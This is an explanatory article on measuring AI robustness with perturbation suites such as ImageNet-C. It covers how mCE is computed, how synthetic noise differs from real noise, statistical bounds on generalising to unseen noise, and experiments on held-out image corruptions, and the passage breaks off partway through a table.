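# Testing AI robustness with a few kinds of noise: whether results carry over to real-world noise, and how to choose the tests

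## What a perturbation suite measures

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs get worse. A photograph may be blurred, a voice recording may contain traffic noise, and a typed question may have spelling mistakes. To measure robustness, testers usually take a test set with known answers, use software to damage copies of it in a few chosen ways, and count how many answers the model still gets right. The chosen kinds of damage and their strengths make up a perturbation suite.

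A high score on such a suite is evidence that a model can handle the kinds of noise in it. Developers and buyers tend to expect a model that has passed ten or fifteen kinds of noise to cope with untested kinds too, because nobody can list in advance everything that lenses, microphones and users will do. Formal definitions are just as broad. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites a draft international standard that defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances". A suite tests only a few circumstances, so claiming that its results carry over to others requires separate evidence.

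### The basic terms

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not affect the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that adds typing errors to text in twelve languages. It skips numbers and number words, because a typo that turns a 3 into a 4 would change the answer to an arithmetic problem.

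A perturbation family is the set of all perturbations that one procedure can make. Motion blur of any length is one family for images, and replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard is one for text. Severity is the strength setting within a family, such as the length of the blur or the number of typos per hundred words, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10, 40 and 70.

Severity levels rank the perturbations within one family by how bad they look to a person, and they are a poor guide to difficulty across families. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 49 kinds of image change. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, the mildest setting of glass blur (the look of a frosted window) lowered nine models' scores by 8.1 percentage points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered them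 by 1.6. Glass blur also lowered scores more at its low setting than at its high one.

Fog in a photograph and a typo in a message are corruptions, meaning perturbations that nobody designed against a particular model. An attacker tailors an adversarial perturbation to one model, often using the model's gradients (the derivatives that show how the output responds to each part of the input).

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing inputs, and natural if it comes from unmodified inputs collected under other conditions. Adding fog to existing photographs with software is a synthetic shift, while ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs of objects in varied scenes, is a natural one. For text, injected typos are a synthetic shift. *The Effect of Natural Distribution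 Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) describes natural shifts in which models built around a reading-comprehension test on Wikipedia passages are given new questions on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The severity of a natural shift can't be adjusted, and usually nobody can specify exactly what changed.

Average-case robustness is the expected performance when perturbations are drawn at random from a stated distribution. Worst-case robustness is the performance under the most damaging perturbation in a stated set. The two can differ widely. For Qwen3-VL-30B, one of the models that Saxena and colleagues tested, removing the image lowers the MMBench score by 47.7 points. Across all 133 test settings, the mean loss is about 1.7 points, or 3.5% of that drop, while the worst single setting lowers the score by 29.4 points. In text, *Same Question, Different Answers*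 (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reworded the questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% correctly in the original wording and 73.7% on average across the wordings, but it answered only 58.5% of the questions correctly in every wording.

Saxena and colleagues define the worst case as the one setting that does the most harm across the whole test set, whereas Faghih and colleagues take the worst wording for each question, which is a stricter test. Both scores depend on how many perturbations the tester tried. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), the score of Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat falls from 29.18 with a single wording to 9.38 with the worst of eleven. Adding wordings can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so the score means little unless the number of wordings is reported with it.

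### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Much of current practice follows ImageNet-C, the suite that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote 15 procedures for spoiling them, in four groups:

| Group | Corruption types |
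|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. Where they could, the two authors also varied the corruption within a severity. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every corruption also includes a little compression.

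The rules allow training on almost anything except the 15 types themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four spare types for tuning, one per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation), because a developer who fits a model to the test corruptions will overestimate its robustness. The base images also matter. An earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reported that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

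The inference from listed to unlisted noise originates in the paper's claim that progress on the benchmark "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are diverse and numerous. One of its experiments shows why diversity helps. Putting a noise-removing filter in front of a classifier raised the overall error score from 76.7 to 82.1, because the filter also smoothed away detail in images with other kinds of damage. A suite of noise types alone would have missed this. The experiment is a good argument for using fifteen families of corruption rather than three, but it doesn't show whether fifteen are enough.

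The overall score in question is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^{f}_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The tester adds up the five error rates for each type, divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and averages over the types:

$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

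The score divides a model's error on each type of perturbation by AlexNet's error on the same type, because some types are harder than others. AlexNet's mean error is 92.3% under impulse noise and 56.5% under brightness changes. AlexNet therefore always scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

The table calculates corruption error for two invented models, A and B, on a suite shortened to three types. For Gaussian noise, model A has error rates of 30, 38, 50, 62 and 75% at the five severities, which add up to 255. AlexNet's real mean error on the same noise is 88.6%, so its five error rates add up to 443. A's corruption error is therefore 255/443, or 57.6%.

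| | Gaussian noise | Fog | JPEG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, mean error (%) | 88.6 | 81.9 | 60.7 | 77.1 |
| Model A, mean error (%) | 51 | 60 | 58 | 56.3 |
| Model B, mean error (%) | 75 | 60 | 40 | 58.3 |
| Model A, corruption error (%) | 57.6 | 73.3 | 95.6 | **75.5** |
| Model B, corruption error (%) | 84.7 | 73.3 | 65.9 | **74.6** |

Model B has the better mCE, although model A makes fewer mistakes. Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives a point of error on an easy corruption more weight than a point on a hard one. Here, a JPEG point counts about one and a half times as much as a noise point. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mCE equals the mean error, and model A scores better. The choice of baseline can therefore change which of two close models ranks higher, so scores computed with different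 baselines should not be ranked together. Saxena and colleagues, who reuse the formula, divide by Gemma-3-12B's errors on one test and Molmo2-8B's on another.

The mCE also mixes robustness with accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50, a later classifier, scores 76.7 against AlexNet's 100, but it also misclassifies only 23.9% of clean images, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. On that measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Effective robustness, a later measure, addresses the same problem by counting only the accuracy under a shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

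### From the definition to the benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is the average probability that the classifier still returns the right label $y$ when a corruption $c$ from the set $C$ is applied to an input $x$ from the ordinary data $\mathcal{D}$. The average weights each corruption by approximately how often it occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness replaces this average with a minimum over all small changes to the input.

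The benchmark does not include such frequencies. It weights the 15 types equally in the final score, and the five severities equally within each type. The score still measures average-case performance, but over a distribution that the designers chose for convenience.

How much this matters depends on the models. The mCEs of models A and B are less than one point apart, but which model makes fewer errors depends on the mix of corruptions. If 80% of the spoiled images from a car park camera at night have noise, 10% have fog and 10% have compression damage, the mean errors in the table imply that A gets 52.6% of them wrong and B 70.0%. If 80% of the spoiled images on a website have compression damage and the other two types share the rest, A gets 57.5% wrong and B 45.5%.

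### Three gaps between suite and deployment

The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs, noise included, that a system receives in use. If $p_c$ is the share of those inputs with condition $c$, counting "no damage" as a condition, and $A_c$ is the model's accuracy on them, then its overall accuracy in use is $\sum_c p_c A_c$. A suite $S$ instead measures $\sum_{c\in S} w_c \tilde{A}_c$, where $w_c$ is the weight the designers chose and $\tilde{A}_c$ is the accuracy on simulated damage. Unless errors happen to cancel, the two agree only if $S$ contains every condition that matters, the weights match the real shares, and the simulated damage is as hard for the model as real damage.

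ImageNet-C leaves out some flaws that occur in real pictures. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) labels the flaws in photos that blind people took to get help with the things shown. These include blur, bad exposure, a finger over the lens, objects cut off by the frame and pictures that need rotating. ImageNet-C has no type for the last three. It also has none for upsampling, the enlarging of an image by interpolation, which ordinary software may do before a model receives the picture. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, strong upsampling was the most harmful change on MMBench and removed 65.6% of the accuracy that the pictures contribute. The closest type in ImageNet-C is pixelation, but its strongest setting lowered scores by only about 6 points for the Qwen models and 13 for the InternVL models, so a good pixelation score would have been a poor guide to the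 harm from upsampling.

**Wrong weights.** *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests how well models identify what a user wants under four text perturbations. Among the 28 models with usable clean accuracy, lowercasing did no measurable harm, removing punctuation did almost none, and swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on average. Typos caused most of the loss, and their effect varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean requests, lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though this ratio is rough because it rests on 500 requests and one random draw of errors. Weighting the perturbations equally hides such differences. A model that loses 12 points to typos, 2 to word swaps and nothing to the other two has a mean loss of 3.5 points, but users who make typos in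 nearly every message will see a loss close to 12. This is the easiest of the three gaps to fix, because anyone with the separate scores can average them again with better weights.

The name of a simulated corruption is weak evidence of which real condition it can stand in for. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compares how models that label every pixel of a street scene score under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and on photographs taken in real fog, snow, rain and night. Across models, the average synthetic score correlated with the average real one at 0.759, where 1 is perfect, though part of this may only reflect that better models do better on everything. The correlation was 0.867 between simulated and real snow, 0.349 between simulated and real fog, and 0.270 between brightness changes and real night. Simulated frost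 tracked real fog better, at 0.680, than simulated fog did. Even a simulation that correlates well with real conditions can misjudge how much accuracy every model will lose, because correlation measures only the order and spacing of the models' scores.

The same problem arises with typing errors. Zhao and colleagues gave one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, school mathematics problems with typos from three sources. At the highest typo rate, the model scored 12.0 with random letter errors, 16.4 with errors from Wikipedia's edit history and 38.8 with errors from their own keyboard simulator. At the lowest rate, it scored 46.9, 53.3 and 53.8 respectively. The Wikipedia errors are an imperfect stand-in for real typing because they include some word changes that alter the meaning. "Robust to typos at 70%" can therefore describe very different levels of performance, depending on the source of the typos.

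## What a finite set of tests can imply about unseen noise

A model's scores on 15 families of noise support a conclusion about a sixteenth only if some assumption links the sixteenth to the other 15. The most convenient assumption is that the tester drew the 15 at random from the noise the system will encounter. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not choose the ImageNet-C types that way, but the assumption is a useful start because it lets us calculate definite numbers.

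### Fifteen families drawn at random

Suppose that each noise family makes up some share of the deployment distribution, and that a tester draws $n$ families independently, each with a probability equal to its share. The tester measures the model's accuracy on every drawn family and takes the mean, $\bar{A}$. The quantity of interest is $\mu$, the model's mean accuracy over all the noise in deployment. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far the mean of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value:

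$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\bar{A}-\mu|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $t$ gives the 95% margin of error:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}=\sqrt{\frac{3.69}{30}}\approx 0.35 \quad\text{for } n=15$$

A model that averages 80% on 15 random families could therefore have a true average of 45%. That 35-point margin shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so reducing it to 5 points takes 738 families.

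Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it allows for any spread of accuracies. If the 15 scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a t-interval would give a margin of only 5.5 points. But the t-interval estimates the spread from the drawn families, which would probably not include a rare family that ruins the model's accuracy.

Testing more images per family doesn't help much either. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats the conditions a model meets in training and in use as draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, a test set with 15 families of corruption contains 15 draws, even if it has millions of images. The paper's bound has two error terms. One goes to zero as the number of examples per condition grows, and the other does so only as the number of conditions grows.

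A mean can also hide complete failures. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give the example of a model with an average error of 25% that makes no mistakes in three quarters of conditions and is always wrong in the rest. They instead count failures, where a family fails if the model's error on it exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, such as 30%.

If a share $p$ of the deployment noise comes from failing families, the chance of drawing 15 families and seeing no failure is $(1-p)^{15}$. This is 5% when $p=1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 0.18$, so 15 passes out of 15 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 18% of the noise. Lowering that bound to 1% requires 299 passes with no failures, the smallest $n$ for which $0.99^n\le 0.05$. After $n$ passes with no failures, the bound is approximately $3/n$.

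| Families drawn | 95% margin for mean accuracy | Largest failing share after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 points | 53% |
| 15 | 35 points | 18% |
| 50 | 19 points | 5.8% |
| 300 | 8 points | 1.0% |

One failure in 15 raises the limit from 18% to 28%. Choosing between models also raises it, because the calculation applies to one model chosen before the test families are drawn. If a buyer tests 20 models on the same 15 families and keeps one that passes them all, the limit has to hold for all 20 models. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05/20 in the formula gives a limit of 33%.

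Training on the drawn families makes the problem harder still, because the developer is in effect choosing from a vast number of possible models. Dwork and colleagues calculate how many conditions a developer must draw for training so that the model passes on nearly all the others, assuming that at least one available model passes on every condition. The number depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of conditions that the available models can pass and fail in every possible combination, with a small gap between the passing and failing error rates.

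In a perturbation suite, a pass on blur alone gives no information about fog if the available models include every combination of passing and failing on the two. If all the conditions are sufficiently alike, the dimension is 1 and a few draws give a lot of information about the rest.

### Why a hand-picked suite is not a random sample

Some conditions can be drawn at random. Eastwood and colleagues use a collection of wildlife photographs and treat each automatic camera as one condition. If an organisation with 2,000 such cameras picked 15 at random, the figures above would hold for the whole set, as long as nobody replaced or moved any of the cameras.

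Nobody has an equivalent list of noise families to draw from. Test designers choose families they can think of and program, so some have no chance of being selected. Upsampling, for example, is missing from ImageNet-C. No sampling bound covers a family that could not have been selected, however many others the suite contains.

The families in a suite also resemble one another. ImageNet-C has three kinds of static and four kinds of blur, and a model that handles one kind of static may well handle the others. If a model always passed or failed every family in a group together, ImageNet-C's four groups would amount to only four draws, and a model that passed every test could still fail on up to 53% of the noise.

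Partial similarity matters as well. If every pair of family scores has correlation $\rho$, the mean of $n$ scores is as precise as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 15 families and a correlation of only 0.2, this comes to 3.9. The real correlations are a matter for experiment, and the studies of held-out image noise supply some of them.

### Known noise in new proportions

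A much better guarantee is available if deployment contains only the tested kinds of noise and nothing is unknown except their proportions. The overall error in use is the average of the errors $E_c$ under each condition, weighted by the shares $p_c$, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$\sum_c p_c E_c\le\max_c E_c$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses this fact to train models for an unknown mixture of known groups. Protecting against every possible mixture means reducing the error on the group with the highest error.

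In the mCE example, if the severities occur in equal proportions, the invented model A has an error of at most 60%, its error on fog, whatever the mix of the three families. Model B's error can reach 75%, its error on noise. A buyer who doesn't know the mix therefore has a reason to prefer A, although B has the better mCE.

The calculation has to include severity too. A's error on Gaussian noise is 75% at the highest severity, so A would exceed the supposed limit of 60% on images from a camera that produces only heavy static. The safe limit is A's highest error on any tested combination of family and severity, of which ImageNet-C has 75.

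The argument also holds only if the score is an average over inputs. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) formally requires the loss to be an expectation, which makes it linear in the mixture. Ranking metrics do not meet this condition. Suppose a detector gives each photographed machine part a fault score, and fog raises every score. The detector may rank all faulty parts above all sound ones within both the clear and the foggy pictures, yet rank a sound part in fog above a faulty part in clear air. Its ranking on the mixture is then worse than on either condition alone.

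Finally, a mixture of foggy pictures and compressed pictures contains no picture that is both foggy and compressed, so such a picture counts as new noise unless the suite includes the combination.

### Noise outside the suite

Test scores alone don't limit how often a model can be wrong on new noise. For any model with perfect scores, there could be a second model that gives the same answers on every tested input and wrong answers on everything else. The two have identical scores, so any formula that uses only the scores gives the same result for both.

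Real models, however, often succeed on inputs unlike any they have seen. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages. By this definition, complex data require extrapolation even when conditions haven't changed. Guaranteeing success on new noise requires an assumption about how it relates to the old noise.

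One can easily pick an assumption that sounds sufficient but isn't. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points on a line. The old data lie at the odd multiples of a tiny step and are all labelled 0, while the new data lie at the even multiples and are all labelled 1. Each classifier is a cut-off that assigns 1 to everything on its left and 0 to the rest.

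The two sets of points are interleaved, so they are almost impossible to tell apart by position. A single fixed rule determines all the labels, and each set has a cut-off that classifies it perfectly. But the cut-off that is perfect on the old points gets nearly all the new ones wrong, and no single cut-off works for both sets. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that if the two sets of inputs may be far apart, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed without labelled examples of the new data, even when one good classifier for both sets exists.

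### Bounds based on distance

When both conditions hold, a bound does exist. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, show for two-class problems that a classifier $h$ from a set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d(\text{old},\text{new})+\lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, and $\lambda$ is the sum of the old and new errors of the best single classifier for both conditions. The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often the pair disagrees on old inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones. If no pair disagrees noticeably more on the new inputs, a classifier that rarely disagrees with the best one on old inputs must also rarely disagree with it on new inputs.

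A tester can estimate this distance without labels by collecting old and new inputs and training a second classifier, of a suitable kind, to tell them apart. If the best such classifier misclassifies 40% of each group, the distance is $2(1-0.4-0.4)=0.4$. If the error on old inputs is 10% and $\lambda$ is 5%, the error on new inputs is at most 10 + 20 + 5 = 35%.

For most of the noise in a perturbation suite, the bound is too loose to be useful, because noise such as fog and heavy static is easy to detect. If a detector errs on 1% of each group, the distance is 1.96, and half of that adds 98 percentage points to the bound, which pushes it past 100%. This can happen even if the classifier handles fog well, because the bound counts any detectable difference as a possible source of error.

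Measuring the distance on a finite sample adds another term to the bound, which grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. With a VC dimension of only 1,000 and a million unlabelled inputs from each condition, this term alone is about 68 points. The bound also needs a sample of the new noise, so it can't cover noise that nobody has recorded.

*Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) extends the approach to several known conditions. It measures how far the new condition lies from the nearest mixture of the known ones, so the penalty for novelty is zero when the new noise only mixes the known conditions in different proportions. This is a reason to include widely differing noise families in the test suite, since less unseen noise will then lie far from every mixture.

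### Bounds based on how far features move

A second kind of assumption is about the model's internals. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) consider a developer who trains against one set of perturbations, $S$, while an attacker uses a larger set, $T$, that contains $S$. The model consists of a feature extractor $h$, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a final classifier that reads the list. The variation $V(h,T)$ is the average, over inputs, of the greatest distance between the features of any two versions of the same input perturbed using $T$.

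If the features barely move under any perturbation in $T$, the final classifier sees nearly the same numbers and the loss can't rise much. In symbols,

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses under the two sets. The constant $\sigma$ limits how fast the outputs change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss changes with the outputs.

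The developer cannot compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function exists, which converts variation under the known perturbations into an upper bound on variation under the unknown ones. The bound must hold for every model in the class and go to zero as the known variation approaches zero.

Such a function need not exist. If $S$ contains only the clean input, every model has zero variation on $S$, however much it varies under blur or fog, so clean tests alone set no upper limit on variation under noise. Dai and colleagues prove that a function exists for linear feature extractors if there is a limit on how unevenly they stretch different directions and both sets restrict the size of the change to the input. An $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to the change in each pixel, and an $\ell_2$ limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change.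 It is not known whether such a function exists for neural networks.

To test the idea on networks, Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some of the models were trained with an extra penalty on variation. They fitted a straight line as the expansion function and used it to predict losses.

| Training perturbation | Variation penalty | Test perturbation | Training-type loss | Predicted loss | True loss |
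|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | no | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 0.93 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | yes | $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 1.26 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | no | $\ell_2$, 1 | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | yes | $\ell_2$, 1 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

A model that gave each of the ten classes equal probability would have a loss of 2.30, so a ceiling of 12.85 rules out very little. In the last two rows, the true loss is higher than the prediction. A line fitted to measured models gives an estimate, which can be wrong even when the new perturbation is just a stronger version of the old one.

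The theory has been more useful as a guide to training. One network trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations kept 66.7% accuracy under them, but only 0.8% when the attacker could also warp the image slightly. Training with the variation penalty raised the latter figure to 34.4% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. Reducing variation under known perturbations can thus help against unknown ones, but accuracy still dropped substantially, so the score on the training perturbation was a poor guide to robustness against the wider attack.

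### When robustness to one perturbation costs robustness to another

The bounds so far allow a model to do no better on new noise than on old. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that the outcome can be worse, because in some problems robustness to one type of perturbation rules out robustness to another.

The proof uses a simplified data model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

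Take $p_0=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$. Each weak feature then has a mean of only $\pm0.02$ and is almost worthless by itself, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A classifier can rely on the strong feature or on the sum, and each choice has its own weakness:

- An $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.04$. Shifting all the weak features by that amount against the label makes them look exactly like the other class. The sum is now right only 2.3% of the time, while the strong feature still gives 95%.
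- An $\ell_1$ attacker has a limit on the total change, here 2. That is just enough to flip the strong feature, which is then right only 5% of the time. The sum, typically around 200, hardly notices.

No other way of combining the features avoids this problem. After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, an input with label $+1$ has a strong feature typical of $+1$ and weak features typical of $-1$. After the $\ell_1$ attack, an input with label $-1$ has exactly the same distribution. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so any answer it gives is right in one and wrong in the other. Its accuracy across the two attacks therefore averages exactly 50%, which is no better than guessing. Stronger attacks within the same limits can only lower that average.

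Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations or shifts of the image. To look for trade-offs in real data, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 against one or both types of attack. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the last column, the attacker picks whichever type works on each image.

| Trained against | $\ell_\infty$ attack (%) | $\ell_1$ attack (%) | Either attack (%) |
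|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

If gaining robustness to one attack did not reduce robustness to the other, a single network could reach 66.2% in the last column, the lower of the two specialists' scores. The network trained on both attacks scores 5.1 points below that. This conflict is much milder than the one in the proof, and training against $\ell_1$ attacks alone even raised accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks from zero to 53.4%.

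The gap was larger on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks scored 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them, although networks trained against only one type each scored at least 71.8% on that type. Part of this shortfall comes from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker without the network becoming robust. The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 78.1% accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack that uses gradients but 14.0% under one that doesn't, so a test suite with only the first attack would have badly overestimated the network's robustness.

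Tramèr and Boneh also tested a combined attack, which used part of the perturbation allowance for a rotation or shift and the rest for $\ell_\infty$ changes. In networks trained on both separate attacks, accuracy fell from 83.8% under the worse of the two to 62.6% under the combined attack on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Separate tests of two perturbations can therefore overstate robustness to a combination of them, even when the combination uses less of each.

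The proof doesn't show that ordinary corruptions conflict with one another. Its attacks work because the attacker knows the label and pushes every feature in the most harmful direction. If the changes of 0.04 had random signs instead, they would almost cancel in the sum, which would still give the right label 97.7% of the time. A change of 2 to one feature picked at random would have a 1 in 10,001 chance of hitting the strong one. A single classifier could then withstand both kinds of noise. Tramèr and Boneh note that studies of ordinary corruptions had also found no single classifier that was best on every type, but they leave open how the two findings are connected.

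## Experiments on image noise left out of training

The most direct way to test whether robustness carries over is to leave a family of noise out of training and then test on it. In a strict test, the held-out noise must also not influence any design choice, such as how strong to make the training noise. Several groups ran such experiments on image classifiers between 2018 and 2024. The early results looked contradictory, and much of the later research aimed to explain why training on one kind of noise improves performance on some new kinds but worsens it on others.

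### Training on one kind of static and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) first compared people with three standard networks on twelve kinds of image change. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and assigned it to one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They did about as well as the networks on small changes of colour and better on the rest, by wide margins on uniform noise, blur and rotation. Under strong uniform noise, one of the networks classified almost every picture as a bottle.

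The group then trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch on distorted pictures. Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, but little of this advantage carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored at chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. People see little difference between the two. Two networks trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight but scored only 11 to 14% on the one kind of noise left out, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

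Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used almost the same design and got nearly the opposite result. For each of 13 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C, they trained a network on the other corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on the omitted corruption averaged 91.9%, compared with 76.4% for a network trained only on clean pictures. For impulse noise, which is closely related to salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2%.

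The gains were largest where similar corruptions stayed in training, as shot and speckle noise did for impulse noise, and defocus and zoom blur did for Gaussian blur. Fog gained only 0.6 points and brightness lost 0.9, but both started at about 90% or higher and had less room to improve. The training corruptions always had the same severity as the test corruption, which made this test easier than the earlier one in that respect.

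Training on a single kind of noise can also improve accuracy on other kinds of corruption. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with Gaussian noise on half the pictures in each batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Part of that gain came from Gaussian noise and two similar types that ImageNet-C includes, but accuracy on the other 12 corruptions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 0.2 points.

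Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. Rusak's group also started from an already trained network and kept half the pictures clean, while Geirhos's group trained from scratch. In the Geirhos experiment, pictures with uniform noise were also grey and had their contrast cut to 30%. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed to the difference in results is unknown.

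The strength of the training noise matters. The best setting was a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Drawing the strength at random from the five values that ImageNet-C uses gave almost the same overall score, 49.2%, but only 45.2% on the 12 other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues chose the best setting by comparing scores on ImageNet-C, so those 12 corruptions influenced the choice even though they were not used in training. The gain of 4.8 points is therefore probably a somewhat optimistic estimate for new noise.

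### Which spatial frequencies the noise changes

Yin and colleagues offer an explanation for much of this pattern. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different widths. The broad ones, called low spatial frequencies, carry gradual changes, such as from a bright sky to a dark field, while the narrow ones, called high spatial frequencies, carry fine detail such as fur and sharp edges. Most of the energy in ordinary photographs is at low frequencies.

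To place a corruption $C$ on this scale, they take the difference between the corrupted picture $C(X)$ and the clean picture $X$, and calculate how much of its energy is at high frequencies:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Here $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Blur is also a high-frequency change because it mostly removes fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies.

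A classifier can use both fine detail and broad patterns in an image. Networks given only high-frequency detail, which is almost invisible to people, still classified more than half of the ImageNet test pictures correctly. Gaussian noise in training makes this detail unreliable, so the network relies more on broad patterns. That helps with other noise that disrupts fine detail but hurts when the noise changes the broad patterns.

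The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after three kinds of training. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image transformations that its designers tuned for accuracy on uncorrupted images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C includes both.

| Test images | Clean training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
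| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
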